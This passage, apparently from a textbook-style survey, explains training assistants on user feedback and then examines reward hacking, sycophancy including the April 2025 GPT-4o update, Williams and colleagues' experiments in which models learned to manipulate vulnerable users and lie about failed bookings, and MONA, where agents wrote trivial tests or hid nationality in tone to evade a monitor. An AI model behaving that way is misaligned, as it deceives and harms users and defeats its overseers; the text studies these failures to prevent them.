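The clip keeps the difference between −1 and 1, so that one surprising token can't dominate the update. The weight $w_v$ is the token's original share of the probability among those four. With invented probabilities:

| Next token after "YES" | Probability without the hint | Probability with the hint | Difference in logs | After clipping and weighting |
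|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 | −0.60 |
| End of the reply | 0.30 | 0.85 | +1.04 | +0.30 |
| Full stop | 0.06 | 0.08 | +0.29 | +0.02 |
| Exclamation mark | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.69 | −0.03 |

The model learns to stop after "YES", which a single vote of −1 would not have taught it.

Most messages don't contain such guidance, however. "Thanks, looks good" earns the reply a +1 but gives the judge nothing to turn into a hint. The evaluative signal is therefore available more often than the directive one, but it provides only one number for a whole reply, while the directive signal provides several for every token. Wang and colleagues add the two training losses with equal weight, and a reply without a hint contributes only its evaluative score.

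### What each signal achieved

Wang and colleagues tested the system with three simulated users, all played by a language model with 32 billion parameters. A student wanted help with maths homework without the bold text and numbered lists typical of AI, a teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments with phrases such as "well done!". The users did not mention these preferences in their opening messages. The assistant had learned a preference once its first reply satisfied it in three sessions in a row. These are the average numbers of sessions this took over five trials, with one model learning from all three users at once:

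| User | Votes and hints | Votes only | Hints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 11.6 | 15.4 | 30.8 |
| Teaching assistant | 8.2 | 12.0 | 34.0 |
| Teacher | 11.4 | 14.8 | 24.4 |

Combining votes and hints was fastest for every user. Hints alone took about twice as long as votes alone, although each hint contained far more information than a vote. Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that this was because hints were rare, but their quality also mattered. In a test with a larger assistant model, the combination took 12.5 sessions on average when the system chose hints by overlap. When it chose them at random, the combination took 16.1 sessions, which was no better than the 15.8 for votes alone.

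Storing notes about the user is a simpler way to personalise an assistant than training it. Two systems that do this took 14.5 and 14.9 sessions in the same test, more than training did. But when each user had a separate model, training with votes and hints took 15.0 sessions on average and both note-taking systems took 15.1. For the student, notes were clearly better, taking 13.4 and 15.6 sessions compared with 19.2 for training.

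All three preferences were also easy to detect from surface features of the text. Real users may have vaguer wishes, and they get tired of correcting an assistant. The student simulation is also somewhat unclear. Wang and colleagues describe a student who wants to hide the use of AI, but their printed instructions forbid the simulated student from asking for that and tell it to seek clear explanations.

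The same system can train agents that operate computers, where the judge reads a program's output instead of a person's message. Adding the judge's votes on single steps to the reward for success raised the final score from 0.19 to 0.25 for an agent that uses tools to solve maths problems, and from 0.31 to 0.33 for one that works through a graphical interface. Running the judge required extra computing power.

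### The person no longer assigns the reward

In OpenClaw-RL, a judge model interprets the user's next message, and the user never gives a number. The user therefore no longer selects R, as defined earlier. In these experiments, the judge was a copy of the small assistant model it was judging, with 4 billion parameters, and using a judge twice that size made little difference.

The judge's instructions can lead it to score users' reactions wrongly. They treat any request for a change as negative feedback and a user moving on as a sign of success. If a user is delighted with a draft and then asks for a more formal version for her boss, the judge would therefore give the assistant a −1. If a user gives up and changes the subject, the judge might give a +1, although it can also choose 0. The instructions also count any successful tool output as a good sign, even if the assistant opened a file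 it had no reason to open.

The hint is interpreted twice. First the judge decides what the user meant, and then the model's reaction to the hint determines which tokens change. If the user says "you should have checked the file first", she has named a better action but hasn't written the reply she wanted. The model has to produce that reply itself, and a weak model may do so badly.

A judge that reads the user's message still has an advantage over one that rates replies alone. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares replies that a model revised using a user's feedback with replies it revised from the conversation alone, and concludes that users notice things that models miss.

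### Learning from the message without a judge

Kleine Buening and colleagues leave out both the vote and the hint. They show the model the user's next message $o$ directly, as if it had been available before the reply, and compare the probability of each token with and without it:

$$A_i = \log\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

They treat this number as the advantage of token $i$. After the user replies "I said YES or NO only", the unwanted words become less likely, so training discourages them. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as what 27 times 4 is, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

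They tested this on about 14,000 real conversations between people and older OpenAI models, chosen because they contained feedback. Training on these conversations improved Qwen3-8B slightly on all five main tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to everyday requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following precise instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval (from 37.9% to 46.1%) but dropped from 9.0% to 7.8% on hard maths and programming questions. With randomly chosen conversations, Qwen3-8B improved less and also got slightly worse at those questions.

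When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the replies in the conversations, its AlpacaEval win rate fell to 18.9%, so imitation alone doesn't explain the method's results. Unlike the OpenClaw-RL experiment, this study used real users' words, but those users were reacting to other models' replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that the method can't distinguish honest corrections from attempts to steer the model towards harmful behaviour.

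### Purchases and complaints in an online shop

Shops also get feedback from whether customers buy something. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (August 2026) used both purchases and conversations from a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Their framework, LOFA, trains the assistant in two stages.

The first stage uses about 6,300 conversations that ended in a purchase. The assistant ranks the available products again, and its reward is $1/\log_2(1+k)$, where $k$ is the rank it gives the product the customer bought. The reward is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. The second stage uses about 7,400 replies that were followed by a complaint, a new requirement or a similar reaction. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, first sorts the reactions and explains what was wrong. Then, as in OpenClaw-RL, the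 assistant is given the customer's reaction in advance and guides its own training token by token.

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Replies that resolved the customer's concern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 54.4% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| Conversations only | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then conversations | 42.1% | 60.2% |
| Conversations, then purchases | 42.0% | 59.2% |

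Training on purchases mainly improved the assistant's product recommendations, and training on conversations mainly improved its responses to concerns. Training on both signals improved both skills, but hardly more than training on each alone. The difference between 60.1% and 60.2% is one reply out of 812. DeepSeek-V3.2 explained the complaints in the training data and also judged whether the new replies resolved the concern, so the second column measures agreement with that model.

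Zhang and colleagues call the two signals behavioural and directive, a division that doesn't quite match the one between evaluative and informative advice. A customer who buys a product picks one item out of many, which is closer to naming the right action than to rating the assistant's ranking. The designer then turns her choice into a reward. But about a quarter of the "directive" examples are plain rejections that don't indicate what the customer wanted instead, so they are evaluations, even though the customer put them in words.

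Training on conversations alone left the success rate for reactions with explicit criticism unchanged at 52.3%, although Zhang and colleagues write that this category was among those with the largest gains. The largest gain was for customers who compared products, from 35.3% to 58.8%, but the test set contained only 17 of those. About two thirds of the reactions contained a requirement that the assistant could have worked out from the customer's profile or from common sense. For these, the success rate rose from 46.1% to 53.1%, and leaving them out of the training data reduced the full system's performance most.

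## Agents that learn to win approval without doing the task

Suppose a household robot can either sweep spilt flour under the rug, which leaves the floor spotless, or vacuum it up, which leaves a faint streak. The owner only glances at the floor afterwards. She says "good" 90% of the time when the robot has swept the flour under the rug and 70% of the time when it has vacuumed.

With labels of +1 and −1, hiding the flour earns 0.8 on average and removing it earns 0.4. After ten labels for each action, hiding has the higher average with a probability of 81%, and after fifty with a probability of 99%. Advise would do no better. At $C = 0.8$, ten labels for each action give hiding an expected lead of four net "right" labels, which multiplies its odds by 256. A hundred labels for each action raise the expected lead to forty.

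Random errors in feedback slow an agent's learning but cancel out in the end. The owner's mistake persists because it depends on how the floor looks, which the robot controls. A robot that picks between the two actions at random gets approval 80% of the time and removes half of the spills. Once it has learned to hide every spill, it removes none but gets approval 90% of the time, so anyone tracking only approval would think the training was going well.

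An evaluator may also give too much approval to just one action in a thousand. An agent that acts at random rarely takes that action, so the error does little harm. But training makes actions that earn extra approval more common, so the rare action can become the agent's usual behaviour. Researchers call this reward hacking. The loops of praised moves that Ho and colleagues' dogs could exploit are a simple case.

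### Do people reward agreement?

The best-known blind spot of people who rate language models is that they like to be agreed with. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or of their interests. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how strongly human ratings favour such replies. They used a language model to grade how far each reply agreed with the user's claims, in three sets of human comparisons. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

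| Set of comparisons | Who judged | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the part of a user | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Some of the preference for agreement is justified, because a model should agree with a valid claim. But Chatbot Arena's voters clearly favoured replies that sided with a user who was wrong, and a model trained on their votes could learn to side with such users. The Community Alignment annotators did not show this clear preference, so a designer can reduce the problem by choosing whom to ask for feedback and how to ask them.

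### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company saw that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI adds that user ratings sometimes favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

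A new reward can outweigh an existing one even when the existing one stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and users' ratings score the flattering one 0.2 higher. If the two signals have equal weight, the honest reply scores 0.1 higher overall. If the designer doubles the weight of the ratings, the flattering reply scores 0.1 higher. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's account, which it calls an early assessment, does not measure how much each change contributed.

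The company's checks had a similar weakness. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Such tests use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, so the test partly relied on the same signal that the training had just pushed up. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went with the users' positive reactions. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

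Sycophancy also has sources other than human ratings. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterwards. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The largest single rise after the training on example answers came during reinforcement learning on checkable answers, which followed preference training. In that stage, OLMo 3's rate of agreeing with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5%.

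This weakens the common claim that RLHF creates sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. But the three open models learned from fixed sets of comparisons. A company that trains on its own users' ratings can repeat the process with each new version, and each version can build on the ways of winning approval that the last one learned.

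### Training on users who can be won over

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated that process. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model talks with simulated users, whose opening situations come from a pool of about 128,000.
2. Another language model plays the user and rates the replies from 1 to 10.
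3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. The model trains on these labels with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings.

They built four settings in which a user's approval and a user's interests can differ:

| Setting | Why they differ | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | The user wants support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
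| Booking a ticket | The user can't see that the booking tool has failed | Claim that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky action | The user enjoys the action at first and then rates later replies higher | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user likes agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

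A model that can identify vulnerable users can learn to give them encouragement instead of honest advice, even when most users prefer honesty. Suppose vulnerable users approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of honest advice 40% of the time, while other users approve of encouragement 20% of the time and of honest advice 80% of the time. If the model must treat everyone alike, encouragement wins more approval only when more than about 55% of users are vulnerable. If it can recognise vulnerable users, it wins more approval by encouraging them however few there are, because what a user reveals is part of the state and the model can learn a different action for each state.

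Williams and colleagues found this pattern in the therapy setting. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while behaving well with everyone else. In one test, the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the model learned to treat those who liked red as vulnerable. In another, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

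Two remedies did not work well. Mixing in safety data had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting it led the model to switch from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such weather, a form of deception the filter was less likely to catch.

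Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training, and they showed none when 2% of users were vulnerable. This is unsurprising, because such tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the behaviour.

No real people took part in these experiments, and the settings were designed to reward manipulation. The booking tool always failed, and risky actions always turned out pleasantly at first. The experiments therefore show that this kind of training can produce manipulation, but not how often it would do so with real users. Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and co-workers in which RLHF led models to mislead real human evaluators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that paid evaluators are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the particular evaluator and can only learn tricks that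 work on average.

### MONA: approval instead of results

Agents can exploit approval, but *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes using it as a safeguard. The paper distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step hacking, one bad action earns a high reward. Multi-step hacking takes at least two actions, none of which is enough by itself, as when an agent disables a sensor and then does what the sensor would have caught. An evaluator can easily miss multi-step hacking because each action may look harmless.

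MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. An ordinary agent chooses actions by their reward plus all the rewards that follow. A MONA agent chooses

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right]$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, her estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. She has to make this estimate without seeing how the action turns out. The agent ignores all later rewards, as TAMER does, but here the purpose is to leave it no reason to prepare a trick that pays off later.

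In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, the agent should push one box into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can score twice. Suppose the intended route takes 6 steps, for a total of 0.94, and the trick takes 20, for a total of 1.80. An ordinary agent learns to value the push that blocks the camera because of the points that follow it. A MONA agent gets only −0.01 for that push, plus whatever approval the overseer gives it. She can withhold approval because she sees no good reason to put a box there, even if she doesn't recognise the push as cheating.

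*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the original project's released data. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning used the trick in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, those rates were 0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also ran two tests with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, each with two steps:

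- In the coding test, the model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. Its reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thorough they were. The ordinary agent learned to write tests so simple that almost any program would pass. The MONA agent earned less reward, but its programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.
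- In the loan test, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The training data made nationality a perfect guide to the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow was right only 70% of the time. The ordinary agent learned to pass the nationality on through its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

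Both agents received the same rewards for the same steps, so the difference came from how far ahead training counted rewards. But the loan test is weaker evidence that agents learn to evade monitors. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model was reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

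### What MONA costs and what it misses

The overseer's approval must not depend on results. In a variant of the loan test, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the quality of that decision served as the approval for the rewritten text. The agent again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that tone. Approval from a prediction market or a research team can fail similarly if the experts correctly predict that a trick will score well but don't mention that it is a trick.

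This restriction can also keep an agent from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't understand. In a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a move, now known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would be unlikely to have approved of it in advance, so a MONA agent would probably not have learned it. Go has a perfect reward, so giving up such moves there would bring no benefit. Where the reward is flawed, a move that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the flaw, and the overseer cannot tell which. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought it would be enough to monitor those systems and fix problems as they appeared.

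MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacking. In the coding test, a model could still write a program that looks up the expected answers. Flattery is single-step too, because one reply is enough to earn the thumbs-up, so MONA would not have prevented GPT-4o's flattery or most of what Williams and colleagues' models learned. It might have helped with the advice on risky actions, where the model benefited from pushing the user into something that raised the ratings of its later replies. An agent can also still gain by making its next action look wiser to the overseer than it is.

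The approval doesn't have to be perfect. In the coding and loan tests, it covered only part of what mattered. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a known correct policy, and Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to it. The agent then did the task less consistently, but even with a lot of noise it could do well without cheating if it looked a suitable number of steps ahead. Heath instead took the approval from small models trained to predict whether an action belonged to intended or cheating behaviour. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and ran most settings only once. An agent that rarely gets a box into the hole has little opportunity to cheat, so this result is almost no evidence about whether learned approval is safe.

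### Approval-directed agents

The idea behind MONA goes back to 2014, when Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, described an "approval-directed" agent. This agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action if she thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Farquhar and colleagues cite the proposal as having a similar aim to MONA, the training method they developed and tested.

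Christiano's argument was mainly about what happens when something goes wrong. An agent that pursues the wrong goal has a reason to hide the mistake from the people who could correct it. If an approval-directed agent's overseer rates actions carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, and the overseer can notice this and rate more carefully. The drawback is the same as for MONA, because the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer.

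The rating scale can affect how much risk an agent takes. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent has to decide whether to drive across a bridge. It puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes the overseer knows whether the bridge will collapse. If she gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses. If she instead gives −1,000 to crossing a bridge that collapses, the expected rating is about −9, so the agent takes another road. Advise uses only labels that mark the right action, which don't show how bad a wrong action would be.

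The proposal also doesn't remove the blind spots. An agent that searches through enough possible actions may find one whose description alone persuades the overseer to approve it. Christiano hoped the overseer would stay somewhat more capable than the process that comes up with the actions, with help from earlier AI systems as the agents improved.

### Would instructions avoid the problem?

Instructions would prevent this in the example of the flour. The owner approves of the clean floor because she can't see what is under the rug, but she would never tell the robot to put the flour there. If she says "vacuum it up" and the robot learns to do what she says, it gains nothing by making the floor look clean. She was wrong about what the robot had done, but an instruction doesn't depend on her knowing that.

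However, the robot can then do only what she thinks of. Farquhar and colleagues show the difference with a simple proof. Suppose an expert can correctly estimate how well things would go if the agent took a given action and she then took over. An agent that copies her does exactly as well as she does. A MONA agent that uses her estimates as approval does at least as well, and better wherever she rates some action above the one she would have chosen herself. Only evaluative advice lets the agent benefit when she recognises a good action that would not have occurred to her.

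A user can also base her instructions on false information from the agent. If the assistant falsely tells her that it has booked her flight, she will tell it to book the hotel next. An agent that plans ahead and is rewarded for following instructions may even gain by steering her towards requests that are easy to fulfil. An agent that ignored later rewards would not have that incentive, as in MONA.

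Some advisers ask for the wrong thing. One of Williams and colleagues' simulated users is a pharmacist with a gambling problem who is thinking of selling medicine from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. She tells the chatbot, "I just need someone to tell me it's okay to take this risk." The model had learned from ratings to praise her plan and advise her on how to avoid being noticed. A model that simply followed her instruction would also have told her to go ahead.
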